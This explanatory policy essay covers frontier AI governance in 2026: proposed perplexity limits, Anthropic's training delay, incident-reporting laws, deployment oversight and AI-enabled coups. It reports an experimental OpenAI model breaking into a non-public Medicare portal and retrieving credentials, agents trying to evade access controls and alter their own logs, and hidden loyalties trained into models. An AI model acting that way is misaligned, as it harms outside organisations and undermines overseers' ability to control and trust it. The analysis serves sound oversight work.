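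OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a partial solution on November 22. Developers would agree not to cross certain limits until they could understand and monitor their models well enough, for example with a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. He suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token in a text (lower is better). The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives some of OpenAI's published figures, as logarithms. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and OpenAI saw powerful abilities in hacking and mathematics emerge below 0.8. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.7 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be.

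A shared number would make it easier to tell whether a company had kept its word, but perplexity has serious gaps. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it measures only pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which is almost three years older, because most of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages. A company could therefore stay within the limit and still build a far more capable system. Scores also depend on how a company divides text into tokens and which texts it tests on, so two companies' numbers may not be comparable.

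International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, adds that Pachocki did not specify the safety milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. Without those details, rivals have nothing definite to accept or refuse. OpenAI also showed them more clearly where it stands by publishing its scores. In the race model, this could be dangerous if a close rival learns from the scores that it can catch up. Publishing them may still be worth the risk, because companies can't agree on a limit while each hides how close it is to that limit.

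Meanwhile, all the main groups of developers kept releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay and Fable 5.2 in November. Mowshowitz's *AI #195* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Google's Hydrogen and Neon, and the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen4 Max among that month's new models. These releases show that by the end of November, the calls to slow down had not produced a general slowdown that customers or competitors would notice. They don't prove that the calls were insincere, since companies may have trained the models before calling for a slowdown.

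### Anthropic delays its next model

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), the company wanted the time mainly to protect its model weights and improve the model's alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if necessary. He also announced the 14-day wait before using a new model for capability research and the hold on general releases.

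Tech Trenches objects that outsiders can't verify the delay. Anthropic moved the start from November to January, but nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, and Anthropic alone decides when the safety work is good enough. The blog accepts that some delay took place, because Anthropic mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October 26 stock market filing, where a false statement could have legal consequences. Anthropic told investors in that filing that the delay was a risk, and Amodei's essay presented it to the public as a safety measure five weeks later.

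People also disagree about how much the six-week delay hurt Anthropic. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. If Anthropic is three months ahead of its nearest rival, the delay uses up almost half of that lead. By Gan's figures, however, a company six weeks behind two otherwise equal rivals still has about a 31% chance of winning the commercial prize, compared with 33% if all three are level. The delay would hurt much more if the first company to arrive took everything. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic's products kept appearing on schedule, so it lost no sales to the delay that quarter.

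Other critics think slowing down lets someone worse take the lead. Amodei makes a version of this argument when he rejects a full pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But if the American lead over China is six to twelve months, as he estimates, a six-week delay by every US company would still leave a lead of at least four and a half months. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is larger. The risk of losing it to China is a serious argument against a long pause by one country, but a poor one against a few weeks of security work. A delay that prevents the theft of a leading model's weights may even protect the lead better than rushing would.

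The effect of the delay also depends on how Anthropic uses the chips it had set aside for the training run. Using them for safety research or to serve customers would slow its progress, but if it uses them to improve existing models, its capabilities will keep advancing and rivals will feel the same pressure. Anthropic could settle much of the doubt about whether it has slowed down by letting an outside evaluator see the original schedule, the reasons for each change and how it uses those chips.

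A company can accept such a delay without waiting for its rivals. For a longer one, it could publicly offer to stop if its rivals did too, naming the companies that would have to join, the work they would all stop, and the outside body that would check that they had stopped. If the others refused, they would have to explain why, and the first company would have lost little by asking.

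## What should outsiders be told, and what should they decide?

A company that offers to pause if its rivals do needs an outside body to confirm that everyone has stopped. Outsiders rarely know enough to confirm this, because most of their information about unreleased systems comes from the developers. Sometimes outsiders don't even know that an AI system has accessed their own computers.

### The Medicare breach

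In June 2026, OpenAI asked an experimental model about government spending on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. The model was supposed to use published statistics. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which reproduces much of OpenAI's account, the model had trouble finding the answer and discovered a way into the non-public part of a statistics service for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. It ran commands there, retrieved internal files and wrote new ones. OpenAI never meant to release this model and ran it without the full safeguards of its public products.

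Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs much of what followed from emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November. In Australian time, the main events were:

- **June 19:** The model enters the Medicare portal.
- **August 12:** By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach, which it found while reviewing billions of past runs.
- **September 10:** OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare, uses for security tips from the public.
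- **September 11:** The agency's staff find the email almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- **September 15:** They confirm the flaw and take the portal offline.
- **September 19:** The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach.

The flaw therefore stayed open for 88 days after the model used it. Nobody noticed for the first 54 days, OpenAI knew for the next 29 without telling the agency, and the agency spent the last five finding the email and checking the claim. Anyone else who discovered the flaw in that time could have used it.

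Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on September 23 and said nobody was believed to have accessed personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on October 6 and said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). When the committee asked why OpenAI had not gone straight to ministers, Kwon said staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts (KBC, *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*).

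OpenAI also made an important error in its first notice. In the September 10 email, it reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, and a briefing for the responsible minister repeated this on September 18. Ten days later, OpenAI said publicly that the model had retrieved credentials. Still, waiting for certainty would have left the portal open even longer. Early notices will often contain mistakes, so the developer should label its findings as provisional and correct them quickly.

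Services Australia had its own reasons for keeping quiet, and its security chief planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. Secrecy is sensible while attackers can still use a flaw. That reason became much weaker once the portal was offline, but the public still waited another week to be told.

OpenAI's later conduct suggests that faster notice is practical. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had alerted the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours, because it now monitors models in real time during training. He also said OpenAI would support mandatory disclosure.

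### What the reporting laws cover

California's SB 53 requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident". The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an archive of AI laws, gives four kinds:

- Someone accesses, alters or steals model weights without authorisation, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. The law reserves this term for risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
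- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

Under SB 53, the developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to tell California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law almost certainly did not apply to the Medicare breach, because the breach hurt nobody and OpenAI has reported no sign that the model deceived the company. The Hugging Face case comes closer to qualifying, because some of the agents tried to alter their own logs.

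New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a shorter deadline. In the text published by the New York State Senate, a developer has 72 hours from when it determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. This makes it harder to postpone the deadline by continuing to investigate. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the act adopts some of California's key definitions, so a breach with no injuries would probably fall outside it too.

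The EU's AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Its definition covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, adds deadlines that range from two days for disrupted infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. The deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, the category that best fits what happened in Australia. But the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the breach took place outside the EU.

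| Rules | Report due if the clock started on August 12 | Who receives it | Would they have covered the Medicare breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | August 27 | California's Office of Emergency Services | Almost certainly not |
| RAISE Act | August 15 | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | Probably not, even if it had been in force |
| EU code of practice | August 17 | The EU's AI Office | Probably not |

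OpenAI's email came after all three dates. But even a report sent on time might not have reached Australia, because none of these rules requires a developer to warn the organisation whose computers its model entered. California's office may pass reports to other US authorities but doesn't have to. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the office's yearly summaries, which start in 2027, will contain only anonymised and combined information.

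A better rule would apply once a developer has good reason to believe that its model entered a non-public system without permission, whether or not anyone was hurt. From then, the developer would have 72 hours to notify the affected organisation's security staff and the national cyber agency, and would have to confirm that someone had read the message. It would publish an account of the incident once the flaw was fixed.

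The rule should cover only non-public systems, because reports of trivial cases would otherwise make the serious ones harder to notice. OpenAI's review also found that agents had retrieved statistics from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The agents tried to get around the institute's access controls and failed, and the material they downloaded appears to have been public. The institute might want to know about the failed attempts, but a monthly summary could cover them.

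Australia may write its own rule. The Insider, a Russian news site citing Australia's ABC, reported that the government planned to introduce an AI safety bill by the end of 2026 and pass it in early 2027. The government had also set up a taskforce to look for gaps in reporting law and check whether OpenAI had broken existing law, though government sources thought a breach unlikely.

### Sharing findings with other developers

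Other developers also need to know about such failures. A warning that agents may attack outside systems when they can't find an answer helps every company check its own tests and does little to make anyone's model stronger. Developers should publish warnings like this. Model weights are at the other extreme, because a careless company that obtained the weights of a powerful but misaligned model could deploy it with little further work.

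Karnofsky recommends selective sharing for the material in between, which is useful both for making a system safe and for making it powerful. Sharing such material can lower the risk of catastrophe at a careful company but raise it at a careless one. Suppose a method would increase a company's chance of building a dangerous system this year from 40% to 60%. A careful company would use the method thoroughly and cut the risk of catastrophe from such a system from 2% to 1%, so its overall risk would fall from 0.8% to 0.6%. A careless company would skip some of the safety work and cut the risk from such a system only from 10% to 7%, so its overall risk would rise from 4% to 4.2%.

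Selective sharing requires someone to judge which companies are careful. The developer that has the method can benefit from calling its rivals careless, and a government may favour companies from its own country. A group of leading companies could use the label to exclude a new competitor. Judging companies by conduct that outsiders can check would be fairer, such as whether they let evaluators in, protect their weights against realistic attacks and report incidents on time. OpenAI would have failed the reporting test in August 2026.

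Excluding careless companies also has a drawback, because they most need better safety methods. They should therefore still get any method that adds little to a model's capabilities.

### Who can stop a deployment

Outsiders who know about a danger can object to a deployment, but few of them have any power to stop it.

| Arrangement | Who can stop a deployment | On what evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | The company | What the company lets the evaluators see |
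| Audits required by law | A regulator or court, if the law makes deployment depend on the audit | The auditor's findings |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission, within the EU | An evaluation of the model, or a breach of the act |
| White House Accord | The company | Internal controls and outside audits |
| Amodei's proposed legislation | The US government | Third-party tests for four kinds of risk |

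METR has worked as an embedded evaluator at Anthropic since October 2026. Someone inside the company can notice that a manager dropped a difficult test or that the company overrode a warning to meet a deadline, which is hard to learn from a finished report. But the access is still incomplete, which Mowshowitz attributes partly to companies protecting their intellectual property. An evaluator who finds a serious danger can't do much if the managers disagree, so the contract should let the evaluator report the danger to a government agency and tell the public that they have done so.

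An audit required by law at least covers companies that would never invite an evaluator in. SB 53 doesn't require audits, but large developers must explain how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and state how much outsiders were involved in assessing each new model. They may not make materially false statements about those risks, but no state official can block a release because an assessment went badly.

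Mowshowitz supports independent audits but doubts they will have much effect. He can't see how to write risk-report requirements that Meta or xAI couldn't easily game, and he notes that Anthropic wrote a separate framework for SB 53 alongside its own safety policy. A regulator could make gaming harder by choosing the auditor and letting it run new tests. The regulator would also need to decide beforehand which results would block a deployment, because otherwise the company could publish a bad audit and release the model anyway.

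The European Commission has the strongest existing powers. Since August 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, and require changes if the evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But its power depends on the European market, so if it withdrew a model there, the developer's staff in California could keep using it.

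The White House accord calls for internal controls, outside audits and a board committee. The Associated Press reported that Trump would name someone to oversee the accord, but it is voluntary and gives that person no legal power to stop a model. A company would also be free to ignore an auditor's warning.

Amodei wants legislation based on five principles:

- Developers assess the risks of their models.
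- Outsiders test the models and audit the developers.
- Embedded evaluators work inside the companies.
- Speed limits prevent full recursive self-improvement.
- Government and industry control the pace at which the most capable models advance.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared AI models to airplanes and proposed mandatory third-party tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could accelerate the other risks. The government would be able to block a model's release if the tests revealed unacceptable risks. He also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. In November he added that federal law should mostly let states go further, and that complying with it shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits.

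The requirement for third-party evidence would be a clear improvement on the US government's suspension of Claude Fable 5, for which Anthropic said it received no detailed written support. But an agency can't always wait for a full assessment, because an attack like the one on Hugging Face can spread within hours. The law could let the agency order a two-week emergency stop on reasonable suspicion. The stop would then lapse unless the agency persuaded a court to extend it, using evidence from an independent tester.

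A power to block releases also wouldn't have helped with the models that attacked Medicare and Hugging Face, because OpenAI was using them internally. The agency's authority therefore has to cover internal deployment. Otherwise a developer could keep using its most dangerous systems as long as it didn't release them.

### An international agency and a halt

National authorities can't stop a dangerous project in a country that refuses to cooperate. Karnofsky's hypothetical agency, IAIA, is meant to address this problem. He imagines an organisation whose experts and arguments are so good that governments follow its recommendations by default. Legislatures could authorise a quick response in advance, and large suppliers of computing power could favour the projects IAIA endorsed. He also suggests, more speculatively, that AI chips could contain features that let outsiders monitor them or shut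 them down.

If these measures failed and someone was about to deploy a catastrophic system, Karnofsky thinks IAIA might recommend that governments suppress dangerous AI projects around the world, including through cyberattacks and credible threats of military force. A company could advocate for this, but governments would have to decide and act. He warns that a badly handled approach could convince a government to deploy its own system before its rivals did.

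Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that governments should agree on an enforceable halt before such an emergency. They believe that nobody knows how to give a superintelligence the goals its makers intend, so whoever builds one first will lose control of it. If that is right, a careful company can't make the race safe by winning it. One country that keeps going can undo everyone else's restraint, so they want a treaty that governments would back with force if necessary. Such a treaty may be practical because training the strongest models takes huge numbers of specialised chips that only a few companies can make. Inspectors could track the chips and monitor large data centres.

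Many people, including Amodei, reject the argument's main premise. Others accept that the danger is serious but doubt that inspectors could keep up. If better algorithms halved the required number of chips every year, a system that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 100 in ten years. A treaty would then have to lower its limits repeatedly or restrict research as well as chips. The treaty could still gain the world several years, which supporters might consider well worth the effort.

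Enforcement could also cause the disaster it is meant to prevent. An attack on a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start a war, and the intelligence behind it could be wrong. More reliable inspections make such a mistake less likely, but the countries most likely to cheat are also the least likely to let inspectors in.

Karnofsky's last resort would impose restrictions only when the danger was imminent, so countries that never faced such a danger would keep AI's benefits. But governments might have only days to decide, with disputed evidence and no agreed procedure. A halt agreed by treaty would give them time to set up inspections and agree on how to settle disputes, although they would have to make large sacrifices before most of them were convinced of the danger. They would also have to agree on what evidence would end the halt, because its opponents could otherwise reasonably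 fear that it would last forever.

### Seizing power with the system

An agency strong enough to stop everyone else's AI could keep the strongest system for itself. A developer, a group of its employees or a national government could do the same, even if the system followed instructions perfectly. Amodei warns that AI's power and speed could allow a "surprise seizure of power by a range of dangerous actors".

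Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain how this could happen in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). In the past, anyone who wanted to seize a country needed soldiers, officials and others to cooperate, and these people could refuse. AI systems could replace many of them. The report describes three ways in which this could help a small group:

- A leader could order AI systems that are openly loyal to that leader to do work that human staff would refuse.
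- An insider could train a hidden loyalty into a system. Customers, including the armed forces, would then adopt it without knowing whom it really served.
- A few people could have exclusive access to the best systems for planning, hacking or developing weapons, while everyone who might resist them had weaker ones.

A plot that needed fewer accomplices would also be easier to hide. If each participant independently had a 2% chance of exposing it, a plot with 100 people would have about a 13% chance of staying secret, compared with about 90% for a plot with five.

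The report recommends that developers train their systems to refuse to help with coups, and that they apply this rule to their own executives and to governments. Helpful-only versions would undermine the rule, so a developer should record every use of one and let nobody approve their own access. Independent auditors should look for hidden loyalties in the training data and the finished model. They would also have to check the models that helped build it, because one of those could pass on its own loyalty. An embedded evaluator would be well placed to do this. SB 53 could also help, because it protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks, although a plot to seize power might not meet the law's definition of such a risk.

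Armed forces need their own checks because a fully automated army could carry out an illegal order that human soldiers would refuse. Amodei suggests requiring autonomous weapons to respond to court orders, legislation and senior human officials. If courts, legislators and officials each had a separate way to stop the weapons, no one person could control them all. A government could also buy systems from several developers, so that a hidden loyalty in one developer's systems would not affect its whole army.

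Some of these checks conflict with other safety measures. Restricting a dangerous system to a small group makes it harder to misuse or steal, but gives that group an advantage over everyone else. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends sharing powerful capabilities among several independent parties. If a system is too dangerous to release, the developer could give supervised access to the executive and also to the legislature, the courts and independent auditors. These other bodies could use it to look for weaknesses in their own defences and to check what the executive was doing with it. Each new user would add to the risk of leaks, but if the executive were the only user, nobody else would have the means to notice or resist a seizure of power.
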